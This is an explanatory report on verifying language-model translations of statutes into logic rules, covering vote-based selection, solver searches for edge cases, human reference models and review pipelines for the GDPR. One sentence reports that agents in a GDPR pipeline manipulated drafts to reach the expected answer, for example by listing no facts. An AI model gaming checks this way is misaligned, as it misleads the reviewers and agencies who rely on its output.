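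| Chance that one run is right | Vote is right if wrong versions are all alike | Vote is right if wrong versions all differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

Voting across runs helps if the errors are scattered, but makes matters worse if most runs make the same error. Hou and colleagues found that choosing from the largest group of translations beat choosing a translation at random. The largest group became unreliable when the translations were spread over many groups, so their method then either merges the top two translations or discards the passage. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a law paper, cites work outside law in which researchers reached 99 per cent soundness by checking several formalizations against each other. Soundness means that the system rarely accepts a claim that doesn't follow from the rules.

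The calculation in the table depends on the runs being independent, and runs of one model on the same text often aren't. If the prompt contains the Dutch article as it stood before the 2022 amendment, every run will leave out the wind-farm exclusion, and the vote will be unanimous. Voting also wouldn't have corrected Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft cases in March, because they recurred on every repeat. If a model gets the same 60 per cent of rules right on every run, voting leaves its accuracy at 60 per cent, regardless of the number of runs. Using several different models may not fix this, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models agreed with each other more often than with the court.

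### Stable errors and useful disagreements

A model can give the same answer on every run and still be completely wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three language models to pick out the genes that met a statistical threshold in a dataset. Repeated runs gave nearly identical lists, but some lists contained none of the genes found by standard statistical software. Three of the 15 models in the insurance study gave the same judgement on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

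Two runs can also differ without either being wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formula. If a model is given both the Dutch turbine article and its explanatory note, which seem to differ on old wind farms, some runs might produce rules that check a farm's age and others might not. That difference would alert a lawyer to a real question about the law, but an agency that kept only the majority version would never see it.

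## Using a logic solver to find where two versions disagree

An agency that has several generated versions of a rule but no reference model can compare the versions with each other. If two versions give the same result in every possible case, it doesn't matter which one the agency keeps. If they differ in some cases, a lawyer can look at those cases and decide what the law requires.

Finding where two versions of the turbine rule disagree takes sixteen comparisons, but a rule with 30 yes/no questions has more than a billion combinations of answers. A solver can search these combinations without trying each one and describe many similar disagreements as a single case.

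### Checking whether two versions are equivalent

*Closing the Loop* explains that a solver determines whether any combination of values makes a formula true. To compare two versions of a rule, a programmer gives the solver a formula that is true only when their results differ. If no combination makes the formula true, the solver has proved that the versions are *equivalent*, meaning they give the same result in every possible case. Otherwise, it returns a case where they differ.

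Suppose one version of the turbine rule is correct and another reverses the wind-farm exclusion. With ⊕ for "one or the other, but not both", the formula is:

(E ∧ R ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬S) ⊕ (E ∧ R ∧ F ∧ ¬S) = E ∧ R ∧ ¬S

The versions differ for every electricity-generating turbine with a large rotor outside the North Sea, whether or not it belongs to a wind farm. These turbines cover two of the sixteen combinations but form one edge case, because an edge case includes only the facts needed for the versions to differ. Without the condition about the North Sea, the edge case would also include turbines there, for which neither version requires a notification.

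Vernie and Grabmair find edge cases with a solver called Z3, in a loop:

1. Ask the solver for any complete set of answers on which the two versions differ.
2. Remove every fact that the disagreement doesn't depend on.
3. Save the remaining facts as an edge case, and bar the solver from returning anything that this edge case covers.
4. Repeat until the solver finds no more disagreements.

For the two turbine rules, the solver might first return an onshore turbine in a large wind farm. Being in a large wind farm doesn't affect whether the versions disagree, so the loop removes that fact, saves the other three and stops.

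Chip designers use the same kind of check to confirm that two circuits do the same thing. Layman Allen did it by hand for law in 1957, using a table of all the combinations to prove that his formal version of part of the US tax code was equivalent to the original. Vernie and Grabmair suggest that the method could also reveal the unintended effects of an amendment. Comparing the turbine rule before and after the Dutch government added the wind-farm exclusion gives only one edge case, E ∧ R ∧ F ∧ ¬S, which is an onshore turbine in a farm of three or more. The government intended that change, but a second edge case would have suggested that the amendment also had an unintended effect.

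### Finding inputs that two versions share

A solver can compare two versions only if they have the same inputs. Graus met this requirement by giving GPT-5.1 the official interface. Vernie and Grabmair let each model choose its own conditions, then identified the ones each pair of versions shared.

The nine models formalized ten EU provisions on subjects from data protection to state aid. Each provision has nested conditions and leads to a yes/no result, such as whether a person has the right to have their data erased. The models were prompted to use knowledge of EU law to write the checklist a lawyer would use, not just reword the text. Each version is a tree with the legal result at the top and the conditions below, joined by "and" or "or".

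Claude Opus 4.6 then matched the conditions that express the same legal concept in different trees. Vernie and Grabmair illustrate the next steps with an invented provision that lets an organization keep personal data if there is a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The two grounds for deletion are that the retention period has expired and that the person has requested erasure. The text deliberately leaves open whether one ground is enough.

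In their example, version A requires deletion on either ground and version B only on both. Version B also splits the request into the different ways of making one. Version A has nothing to match these, so the comparison ignores them and treats the request as a single yes/no question. The shared inputs are the legal basis (b), the expired period (p) and the erasure request (e):

- Version A allows keeping the data if b ∧ ¬(p ∨ e)
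- Version B allows keeping the data if b ∧ ¬(p ∧ e)
- They differ if b ∧ (p ⊕ e)

The sign ∨ means "or". There are two edge cases, both with a legal basis: the period has expired but nobody has requested erasure, or somebody has requested erasure but the period is still running.

*Coverage* measures how much of the two trees the comparison uses. It uses all five of version A's nodes but only five of version B's seven, so coverage is √(5/5 × 5/7) ≈ 0.85. At first, Vernie and Grabmair tried to find one set of inputs for all nine versions. A single version with an unusual structure could then reduce the shared inputs to a few very general concepts, which hid the disagreements they were looking for.

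The matching is probably the weakest step. There is no reference answer to check it against, and two lawyers might match the same trees differently. Vernie and Grabmair therefore tested only whether a model's matches were consistent, by having three models match the versions of three provisions five times each. Only Claude Opus 4.6 matched consistently on all three provisions, so they chose it, while noting that it could be consistently wrong. They inspected its matches and found them mostly accurate, but it had left some conditions unmatched that they would have matched.

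With a missed match, the solver compares less of the two trees. A false match can hide a real disagreement, because the solver treats the two conditions as always true or false together. If the matching model paired "rotor over 2 metres" with "rotor of at least 2 metres", the solver would miss the difference between them. A solver that worked with the actual measurement could return a rotor of exactly 2 metres as a case where they disagree, but Vernie and Grabmair's trees contain only yes/no conditions.

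The solver can also return cases that combine facts that can't occur together. If a rule had one test for whether a rotor was over 2 metres and another for whether it was over 5, the solver might return a turbine that passes only the 5-metre test. Somebody has to discard such cases or add constraints that exclude them.

### Turning edge cases into stories

Some pairs of versions had a single edge case, but one pair had 58,283. To make the lists manageable, Vernie and Grabmair traced each edge case to its *root cause*, the deepest point in the trees at which the two versions necessarily give different answers. In the data-retention example, the root cause is the question of whether the organization has to delete the data. The versions agree about the facts below that point but combine them differently.

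They then grouped the edge cases that had the same root cause and the same logical conflict, and from each group kept the case with the fewest facts. They also limited the list to 25 cases per provision, dropping those with the most facts first, which left 148 cases across the ten provisions. The limit makes the list readable, but disagreements that arise only when many facts coincide are the most likely to be missing.

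Claude Opus 4.6 turned each remaining edge case into a short story. In the story for the invented provision, a hospital holds a patient's treatment records on a legal basis. The retention period expired last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. The lawyer's question is whether the hospital may keep the records. Version A returns "no" and version B returns "yes".

Vernie and Grabmair instructed the model to describe facts without giving legal conclusions, so a story could state what a contract contains but not that a clause is unfair. The model also had to explain the disagreement and label it as either a legal ambiguity or a formalization error. But the same prompt required it to explain why each reading was defensible, which may have biased it toward reporting ambiguity where one version was wrong. Vernie and Grabmair did not test whether the stories match the edge cases they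 were based on.

### How often the versions differed

Nine versions of a provision make 36 pairs, so the ten provisions gave 360. Among pairs with coverage below 0.2, 97 per cent were equivalent, but only because they had too little in common to disagree on much. Vernie and Grabmair dropped the pairs with coverage below 0.4, which left 304.

About half of these 304 pairs were equivalent. That may overstate the agreement, because the solver doesn't check any conditions below the shared inputs. Among the structural measures, coverage barely correlated with the number of edge cases (0.09), so a reviewer can't assume that two trees with nearly the same conditions give the same outcomes.

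Gemini 3.1 Pro's version differed from the other model's in 71 per cent of its pairs, compared with 32 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The lower rate doesn't mean Qwen is more accurate, because if eight models made the same mistake and the ninth got the provision right, the ninth would have the highest rate of disagreement. The rates also varied by at least 50 percentage points between provisions. Each model formalized each provision only once, so some of the differences between models may be variation that also occurs between runs of the same model.

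### A race-detection system for the police

One of the ten provisions, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, bans certain uses of AI. One banned use is sorting individual people by race or other sensitive traits using biometric data, such as facial images. This ban has an exception with two parts, joined by "or". The first part covers labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired" data sets. The second covers "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", and it is unclear whether that data must also be lawfully acquired.

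Suppose version A exempts all law-enforcement use, while version B exempts it only if the data were lawfully acquired. Let C stand for "categorizes people by race", L for "for law enforcement" and D for "data lawfully acquired":

- Version A prohibits the system if C ∧ ¬L
- Version B prohibits the system if C ∧ ¬(L ∧ D)

Neither version prohibits a system that doesn't categorize people by race, and both prohibit one that categorizes them by race outside law enforcement. If a system categorizes people by race for law enforcement, version A always exempts it, but version B exempts it only if the data were lawfully acquired. The versions therefore differ exactly when such a system uses data that weren't lawfully acquired (C ∧ L ∧ ¬D).

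Eight of the nine models split four to four on this point. In the story, a company called SecureBio sells national police forces a system that infers race from people's faces, and the system is not used for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data sets. The versions by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 don't. DeepSeek-V3.2's version is structured differently and is in neither group.

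In the story, SecureBio also markets the system for medical examinations of the dead, which is confusing because a lawyer could easily think that the medical use was the point. This detail probably comes from another ban in Article 5, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, which has an exception for medical reasons. The two versions can give different results for the whole article only if none of its other bans applies, and a medical purpose is one way to rule out the ban on emotion recognition.

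Although the models split evenly, the act's explanatory preamble and the European Commission's guidelines together make a fairly strong case that the ban covers SecureBio's system. The models received only the article, without the preamble. One paragraph of the preamble, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 30*, limits the exception to data sets "acquired in line with Union or national law" and mentions law enforcement as an example of their use. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take the same view, though they don't bind the courts. So does the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary that relies heavily on the guidelines.

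Vernie and Grabmair take no position on which reading is right. They note that the exception is also disputed in legal commentary, but the dispute they cite is about a different case. In AlgorithmWatch's *Upcoming Commission Guidelines on the AI Act Implementation*, 21 civil-society organizations argue that the exception applies only in law enforcement. The Commission also applies it outside law enforcement, for example when a company labels data by ethnic group to stop a hiring algorithm from discriminating.

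The models' versions differ on that case too. Claude Opus 4.6 required both parts of the exception to hold, while Gemini 3.1 Pro required only one. For a system that categorizes people by race, this gives:

| Labels or filters lawfully acquired data? | For law enforcement? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Commission's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| yes | no | prohibited | exempt | exempt |
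| no | yes | prohibited | exempt | prohibited |
| no | no | prohibited | prohibited | prohibited |

Under the Commission's reading, each version gets one of the two disputed cases wrong. A lawyer who saw only the SecureBio story might reasonably choose Claude's version, which would ban companies from labelling their data to prevent discrimination. The grouping step makes this mistake more likely because both disputed cases come from the same clash between "and" and "or", so the method would normally group them and turn only one into a story. When a pair of versions has only a few edge cases, it would be safer to show the lawyer all of them.

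### A clause written at the gym

In the other case that Vernie and Grabmair discuss in detail, one of the versions contains an error. The European Union's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993) protects consumers from unfair contract terms that they didn't individually negotiate. Under Article 3, a term always counts as not individually negotiated if the business drafted it in advance and the consumer therefore couldn't influence it. A business that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it.

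In the story, Maria joins a gym. During the sign-up meeting, the manager makes up a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. Maria can't change the clause, and the manager can't prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's version treats a term as not individually negotiated only if the business drafted it in advance *and* can't prove negotiation. The manager improvised the clause, so under this version it isn't unfair. In the versions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, either condition is enough, so the clause is unfair.

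Vernie and Grabmair conclude that Kimi K2.5 made a mistake, because the rule about proof protects the consumer in a dispute and isn't an extra requirement for her to meet. Their argument is convincing for Maria's case. But "and" and "or" also give different results when a gym drafted a term in advance and *can* prove that it negotiated the term with the customer. Kimi K2.5's version seems to give the better answer in that case, since letting a business prove negotiation would have little point if the proof changed nothing.

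The story may also not properly test the role of negotiation. A term is unfair only if it causes a significant imbalance "contrary to the requirement of good faith", and the story doesn't mention good faith. A lawyer who answered that the clause was fair might have been thinking about good faith rather than negotiation. Vernie and Grabmair warn that a reviewer's agreement with the result of one story is only weak evidence that the whole formalization is right.

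### Errors that the versions share

GLM-5.1's version gives the right result for Maria, but it shares a mistake with Kimi K2.5's. Both treat drafting in advance as part of the definition of a term that wasn't individually negotiated. In the directive, it is only one situation in which a term always counts as not individually negotiated, and there can be others. Suppose the gym admits that it made up the clause on the spot and refused to discuss it. If the condition about proof applies only when a business claims to have negotiated, neither that condition nor the one about drafting in advance is met, and both versions treat the clause as negotiated. The solver would never return this case, because the two versions agree on it.

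This blind spot is unavoidable when the result is yes or no, because two versions that are both wrong about a case must give the same answer. How much it matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. In the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

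The same test suggests that looking for disagreements is more useful than voting. The vote got 15.7 per cent of the questions wrong, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent. For about nine in ten of the vote's errors, then, at least one model had the right answer, and a person who checked every disagreement could have noticed the mistake. That person would also have had to check many questions that the vote got right. With only two or three models, more of the errors would go unnoticed.

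Newer models may make it harder to find errors by comparing versions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Using models from several developers should therefore expose more mistakes, but it may miss those caused by a gap in the text they all received.

A solver can also help find unclear points in a single version, even if every model has written the same rule. Wang and colleagues propose using it to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the non-disclosure agreement that covers information in any "way or form", the lawyer might have to decide whether this includes a secret told over the telephone. Wang and colleagues leave this for future work, so it is unclear how many such questions a lawyer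 would have to answer for a whole statute.

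## Making and using human-checked reference models

If every generated version of a rule contains the same mistake, comparing the versions won't reveal it. An agency can catch such a mistake only if people have worked out for themselves what the law requires. They can write a full reference model, which gives a result for any set of facts, or a list of test cases with the right result for each. Both take a lot of expert time, and people who code the same law often disagree.

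### Building a reference

The team first has to decide which legal texts the reference model covers and as of what date. For example, the correct result for a turbine in a large wind farm depends on whether the Dutch amendment had taken effect, so the team can't determine that result from a reference without a date.

The team also has to record each choice between possible readings and the reason for it. Some of these choices become apparent only during coding. Communications of the ACM reports that the law professor Sarah Lawsky and the computer scientist Jonathan Protzenko spent hours debating one fine point of section 121, the US rule on home sales, which Lawsky teaches every year. Protzenko also noticed that tax law doesn't specify how to round to whole cents. If a coder picks a rounding method without recording it, a later tester may mistake a different but equally lawful amount for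 an error.

Each rule should sit next to the article it comes from, as in Catala, or at least point to it, so that a reviewer can check the rule and find it again when the article changes. When encoding the Australian Copyright Act, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023, *Encoding legislation*) put the section number in each file's name and an asterisk in the description of any term that needs human judgement. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes a more ambitious approach in M++, a language for the French tax code, where programs are meant to follow the law clause by clause as well as produce the right amounts.

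Such links don't help much if the lawyer can't read the code. Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on the EU's data protection regulation, consider it unlikely that the legal experts who have to validate the formulas will know the notation. Test cases get around this problem because a lawyer can write them in ordinary language. Six cases for the turbine rule might look like this, with each later case changing one fact of the first:

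| Turbine | Expected result | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on land, generates electricity, 3-metre rotor | duty to notify | rules never find a duty |
| Same, but only pumps water | general rules only | electricity condition missing |
| Same, but rotor of exactly 2 metres | general rules only | "at least" instead of "more than" |
| Same, but in a farm of two | duty to notify | exclusion starts at two turbines |
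| Same, but in a farm of three | general rules only | wind-farm exclusion missing |
| Same, but in the North Sea | general rules only | North Sea exclusion missing |

If the rules take a yes/no answer instead of the rotor's size, the applicant compares the size with 2 metres, and the case tests only the wording of the question. The last result follows the portal's wording, which differs from the draft decree's on single turbines at sea, so a lawyer has to decide which result is correct before the case can be used to judge any program.

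### How far people agree

People can interpret even a speed limit differently. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes an American experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets from the speed record of the same hour-long commute. At one extreme, no tickets were issued; at the other, there was one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers, who had no legal training, had to decide for themselves whether a run of readings above the limit was one offence or many.

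Coders with legal training still translate the same legal text differently. Witt and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants code sections of the Copyright Act separately. In the first week, the assistants had no contact. In the second, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the main legal terms before coding other sections. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes a similar experiment with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh, who coded some sections under the researchers' supervision and others on their own. Both studies measured how many terms and rules the coders had in common, then measured again after tidying up the code or matching items with the same meaning.

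| Study | Conditions | Shared terms | After tidying or matching | Shared rules | After tidying or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues | no contact | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Witt and colleagues | main terms agreed first | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| *An Empirical Evaluation* | no supervision | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| *An Empirical Evaluation* | supervision | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

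These percentages measure wording, so they exaggerate the disagreement. For the Copyright Act's exception for "research or study", one of Witt's coders wrote a single term, while another wrote eight, separating study from research and lecturing from teaching. The detailed terms can be linked to the general one, so the two versions may well give the same results. But two versions could also share 97 per cent of their rules and still differ on an important exception.

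The teaching probably explains much of the students' high agreement under supervision. The researchers had shown both groups how to analyse the sentences and then watched them do it, so both groups could have learned the same mistake. The supervised sections were also different from the others and may have been easier.

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, tested whether coded rules gave the right results. They trained about 30 people, most of them lawyers, and kept the 14 who coded a practice text and a practice case correctly. Each of the 14 coded seven Italian legal texts. Participants also coded short stories to test each other's rules, and a reasoning program applied the rules to the stories. The average error rate was 6 per cent.

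Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable. But their 6 per cent error rate is probably too low for ordinary practice, because before the test they had dropped the weaker coders and the rest had corrected one another's work. They also expect more errors when the people who code the cases come from outside the group that coded the law.

In one of the stories, Mario poisons his brother Alberto after years of mistreatment. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, or with life if the killer used poison or planned the killing. The participants reached contradictory conclusions. One argued that the mistreatment amounted to provocation, which could offset the use of poison but probably not the planning. Provocation can reduce the penalty for any crime and isn't in the homicide article, so a reference model includes it only if the team decided to cover provisions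 beyond that article.

### Lawyers and programmers on one team

Including someone with legal training doesn't guarantee a correct program. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams a few lines of US bankruptcy law to turn into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The provision lists debts that bankruptcy doesn't cancel: debts from fraud, child support and similar payments, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". A person may have all three kinds of debt, so the tool has to assess each one separately. Only two tools did this correctly, one from each kind of team.

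The law students explained the provision correctly, but their instructions to the programmers were often incomplete. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so a person who also had student loans would get no advice about them. In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program worked and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode. The other successful team consisted of two programmers, one of whom doubted the other's reading and looked it up.

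The participants were students who finished within five hours, so experienced teams should do better. Still, the study suggests that lawyers should take part in testing as well as explain the law. Escher and colleagues found the faults by testing cases in which debtors had several kinds of debt, and a lawyer could have suggested those cases without reading any code. The Catala handbook also recommends that lawyers and programmers write the rules together, instead of communicating only through specifications and test cases.

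Two people who work together can talk each other into the same mistake. An agency could instead have two pairs agree on an interface, code the law separately and use a solver to find the cases where their versions differ. Someone then has to settle the differences, which can make the agreement look better than it was. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which is unrelated to law, three people labelled 50 conversations between users and language models. Their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.79 after one person ruled on the disagreements, but the study attributes the rise largely to that person's consistency. A team that builds a reference model should therefore keep the original versions and report how often they agreed before anyone settled the differences.

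### A full model or a list of cases

With a full reference model, a solver can prove that a generated version always gives the same result as the reference, or find the edge cases where it doesn't. A list of test cases can't prove this, because the generated rules may be wrong on facts outside the list. But the list can be used to test any rules that accept those facts as input, however the rules are structured. Cases taken from court decisions also have more authority than a coder's reading of the law.

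The two kinds of reference can give different scores. For example, Gemini's version of the Korean company rules agreed more often with Bae's hand-written version than with the companies' own statements. Some of the companies may have been wrong about their status, but a comparison with Bae's version alone could not have revealed a misreading that was in both versions.

An agency can use either kind to choose among several runs or to retest the rules after a change. When the wind-farm exclusion takes effect, the result for the farm of three in the table should change, and the other five results should not. The same test can show whether a repair to one rule has broken another.

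Developers also use references to train models or as examples in prompts. They need to keep some back for testing, because a model can repeat a translation it has seen without being able to translate a new law. Lorenzo and colleagues kept back 89 of their Catala provisions for this purpose.

### What 300 passed cases can prove

Suppose an agency draws 300 cases at random from real applications, and the generated rules decide all of them correctly. If the rules get a share p of all applications wrong, the chance of this happening is:

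(1 − p)³⁰⁰

Rules that get 1 per cent of applications wrong have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 of passing a test of 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, and rules with a higher error rate are even less likely to pass. If the rules pass all 300, an agency can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that their error rate is below about 1 per cent. When there are no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so an agency that wants to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent needs about 3,000 cases. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

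This holds only for cases like those in the test. If all 300 come from inland provinces, the result is no guide to turbines at sea. It also stops holding if the agency used the same cases to choose or repair the rules. Suppose a model generates 20 versions that each get 1 per cent of applications wrong, independently of each other. Each has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is:

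1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 0.63

If an agency picks this version, its test score will be perfect even though its actual error rate is 1 per cent. The agency therefore needs to run the final test on cases it has not already used.

Rules can also have a low error rate and still be wrong for everyone in a small group. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 plans a turbine in a large onshore wind farm. Rules that omit the wind-farm exclusion get only 0.1 per cent of applications wrong and have a 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74 chance of passing a test of 300 random cases. One deliberately chosen case, the farm of three, is enough to reveal the error.

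A tester should choose at least one case for every exception and one on each side of every numerical limit. Ohio, for example, taxes alcohol per ounce "or any fraction of an ounce", so 11.2 ounces count as 12. According to Communications of the ACM, the tax software company Avalara had to update its system for this rule. To check whether a program rounds up, a tester needs a case such as 11.2 ounces, because exactly 12 ounces gives the same result with or without rounding. An agency also needs random cases to estimate the error rate, since the tester picked the others for their difficulty.

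### Contested readings, errors and office habits

The most basic objection to a reference model is that it fixes one reading of a text that may allow several. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who coded an Australian statute on financial products, describe a move away from literal translation towards other ways of interpreting the law. Two careful teams using different methods could therefore produce different references. Witt and colleagues add that they can't say definitively how well their rules match the statute, because in Australia the courts decide that.

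An agency can partly meet this objection by marking the disputed cases. It can leave them out of the score, or accept either result until someone with the authority to settle them does so. A generated version then doesn't lose marks for a defensible reading, though the agency still has to choose a reading before it can use the rules.

A reference can also be plainly wrong, as the human-written Catala rule on subtenants may be. A single misspelling can break one. As printed, one participant's translation of the Italian homicide article uses the term `basic_punishment` in one rule and `basic_punishement` in the next. A computer would treat these as unrelated terms, so a conviction would never lead to the 21-year sentence. This may be only a misprint in the paper, but a coder could easily make the same mistake in a reference model.

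Administrative practices are harder to spot because they look like law. Lawsky points out that programs such as TurboTax encode the government's tax forms, which may contain judgements on points where the law is unclear. A reference model based on the forms would include those judgements as if they were law, so a language model that translated the statute correctly could be marked wrong. The official Dutch models also contain placeholders that have no basis in the legal text.

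Both problems are reasons to check the reference whenever it disagrees with a generated version, instead of assuming the generated version is wrong. This won't catch mistakes that the two versions share. To find those, somebody who hasn't seen the reference has to work out a sample of the answers from the legal text.

### Amendments, cost and leaks

A reference model goes out of date when the law changes. The Catala handbook treats monitoring legal changes as part of running a project, alongside testing. This takes many people for a large area of law, and Avalara had more than 100 researchers, including lawyers and accountants, to keep its tax content current. Links from rules to articles reduce the work, but they won't reveal a court ruling that changes an article's meaning without changing its words.

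Cristani and colleagues' participants needed about four seconds per character to code legal text, or two hours per page. *An Empirical Evaluation* gives a similar anecdotal figure of four to five pages a day for a proficient coder, and reports that burnout is very common. At four seconds per character, one person would need about 484 hours, or twelve working weeks, to make a reference model of the Italian Criminal Code, which has 435,939 characters. A second independent version would double the time. Using test cases instead wouldn't necessarily save time, since participants took as long per character to code the stories as to code the law.

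Making a human-checked reference model may cost too much for a rule that affects few people. For a large benefits programme, the cost is small compared with that of a serious mistake. Witt and colleagues give the example of Australia's "robodebt" system, which contained legal errors and raised hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion. An agency with little money could start with the provisions that affect the most people or have the most exceptions.

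Publishing a reference model lets outsiders find its mistakes, but developers can also train language models on it. Those language models may then score well because the answers were in their training data, as Kordjamshidi and colleagues found with SARA. An agency could publish the reference model but keep some test cases secret, then release those after use and write new ones. Changing only the names and amounts in old cases takes less work, but doesn't test whether a language model can handle an unfamiliar exception.

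### An audit of reference answers

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tests whether models make correct decisions quickly enough, for example about pausing a call recorder while a customer reads out card details. A program calculates the correct decisions from rules that Lin and Wang wrote themselves. They audited the answers because earlier checks of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, had shown that a program of this kind can depart from the task description.

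The audit covered six of the benchmark's eight scenarios, with 60 decisions in each. For each of the six, two AI agents worked out the answers without seeing the reference program. One wrote its own program from the rules, and the other went through the decisions one at a time. All 12 agents agreed with the reference on every decision under their default reading of the rules.

Other agents compared the reference program with the rules. The audit produced 57 groups of possible problems, 31 of them about the reference answers, and three agents judged each group. They upheld 12 of the 31, but none of the 12 showed that a reference answer was wrong. Three of the 12 were ambiguities that could have changed 16 decisions. In the assembly-line scenarios, for example, the rules didn't specify whether a scan that the machine couldn't read still counted as a scan.

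No human checked the answers, and Lin and Wang acknowledge that AI auditors may share blind spots with the reference. They didn't publish the agents' full prompts or model versions, so nobody can repeat the audit exactly. For legal work, the audit's most useful result is probably its list of ambiguities. Complete agreement on the default reading would have hidden them.

Lin and Wang had written the rules themselves, so they could resolve the ambiguities by adding two sentences, both of which confirmed the answers they already had. An agency can't add a sentence to a statute to make its reference model correct, so it would have to take those 16 decisions to a lawyer.

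## Review by other language models and by legal experts

Most new laws have no reference model, so reviewers have to compare the generated rules with the legal text itself. A second language model can check every provision cheaply, while a legal expert costs more but may notice problems the model misses. Some recent projects use both, and others rely on models alone.

### A pipeline for the GDPR

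Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, used five language-model agents to translate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. For each article, the pipeline works like this:

1. A drafting agent writes a story of 200 to 300 words that ends with a yes/no legal question. It also writes the article as conditions and exceptions, and lists the relevant facts from the story.
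2. An ordinary program applies the rules to the facts and returns true or false. An exception that holds always defeats the rule, and any fact missing from the list counts as not established.
3. Four checking agents each give a score from 0 to 100. They look at whether the story is relevant and detailed, whether the rules have the right format, whether the result follows from the rules and facts, and whether the rules are faithful to the law.
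4. The drafting agent revises the draft in response to the scores and comments until the average is above 70.
5. The draft goes to human reviewers.

The weak point is the average. A draft with perfect scores for story, format and logic but zero for legal accuracy still moves on to the human stage:

(100 + 100 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 75

Such a draft is quite possible. Rules that state the opposite of the law can still have the right format and lead logically to their result, so they would deserve full marks for both. If the other three scores average more than about 93, the draft passes however low its legal score is. An agency could prevent this by setting a separate minimum score for legal accuracy.

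### What the human reviewers found

The checking agents passed 400 drafts. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning picked the 120 that seemed clearest and sorted them into good and bad cases, which a legal expert then reviewed. Each draft went to only one of the six, so Nguyen and colleagues couldn't measure how far the six agreed. The paper describes the kinds of error but doesn't give the number of good and bad cases. Errors may well be more common among the 280 drafts the six left out.

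The pipeline did well when a right or duty depends on clear triggering conditions. Article 20 of the GDPR, for example, lets people move their data from one service to another. In one story, Sofia wants to take her fitness data to a competing app, but her current provider offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The generated rules amount to this:

```
x has the right to move the data
  if x requests it
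  and the data is about x
  and the processing relies on consent or a contract
  and the processing is automated
  unless this harms the rights of others
```

Sofia meets all the conditions, so she has the right. The provider's refusal correctly has no effect under the rules, because a company can't remove a right by failing to respect it.

In another story about Article 20, the agents wrongly treated a procedural safeguard as a condition of the right. Nina asks for her data, and the rules return that she has no right to it until she completes an identity check. In law, she already has the right, and the company only has to confirm her identity before handing over the data.

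The agents also applied narrow exceptions too widely. In one example, a German manufacturer hires an outside health service to examine its machine operators. The GDPR lets the health service process medical data for occupational medicine, but the generated rules extended this exception to the whole examination programme. They therefore allowed the manufacturer's HR department to use detailed health data, which could include employees' anxiety scores and medication.

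The agents failed to record omissions as facts, which caused problems with duties that a company breaches by doing nothing. For example, a company might never tell a customer how long it will keep her data. If the rule depends on the fact "did not inform the customer" and the list of facts doesn't include it, the rule won't detect the breach.

The rules allowed absolute rights to be weighed against competing interests, which the law doesn't permit. Under the GDPR, for instance, people can always stop a company from using their data for direct marketing. A rule that let the company continue if it had a good enough business reason would remove that right.

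An agent can also get the facts wrong when the rules are right. In one story, a company plans to tick its advertising consent box in advance, but the drafting agent listed facts about the existing form, where the box is empty. The researchers also saw agents manipulate drafts to get the expected answer. If that answer was "false", an agent could list no facts, so that no condition held.

Much of the same team also worked on *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), which covers Article 6 of the GDPR. There, too, the generated rules had simplifications and additions that changed the scope of key terms.

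### De Jure and Code-as-Auditor

In two other pipelines from 2026, language models review and repair the rules without a human stage. *De Jure* (Guliani, Gill and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from US investment law, US health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU's AI Act. *Code-as-Auditor* covers the AI Act, the GDPR and South Korea's data protection law.

| | De Jure | Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|
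| Output | structured records of each rule | code and a checklist of yes/no questions |
| Criteria for the reviewing model | 19 | 5 |
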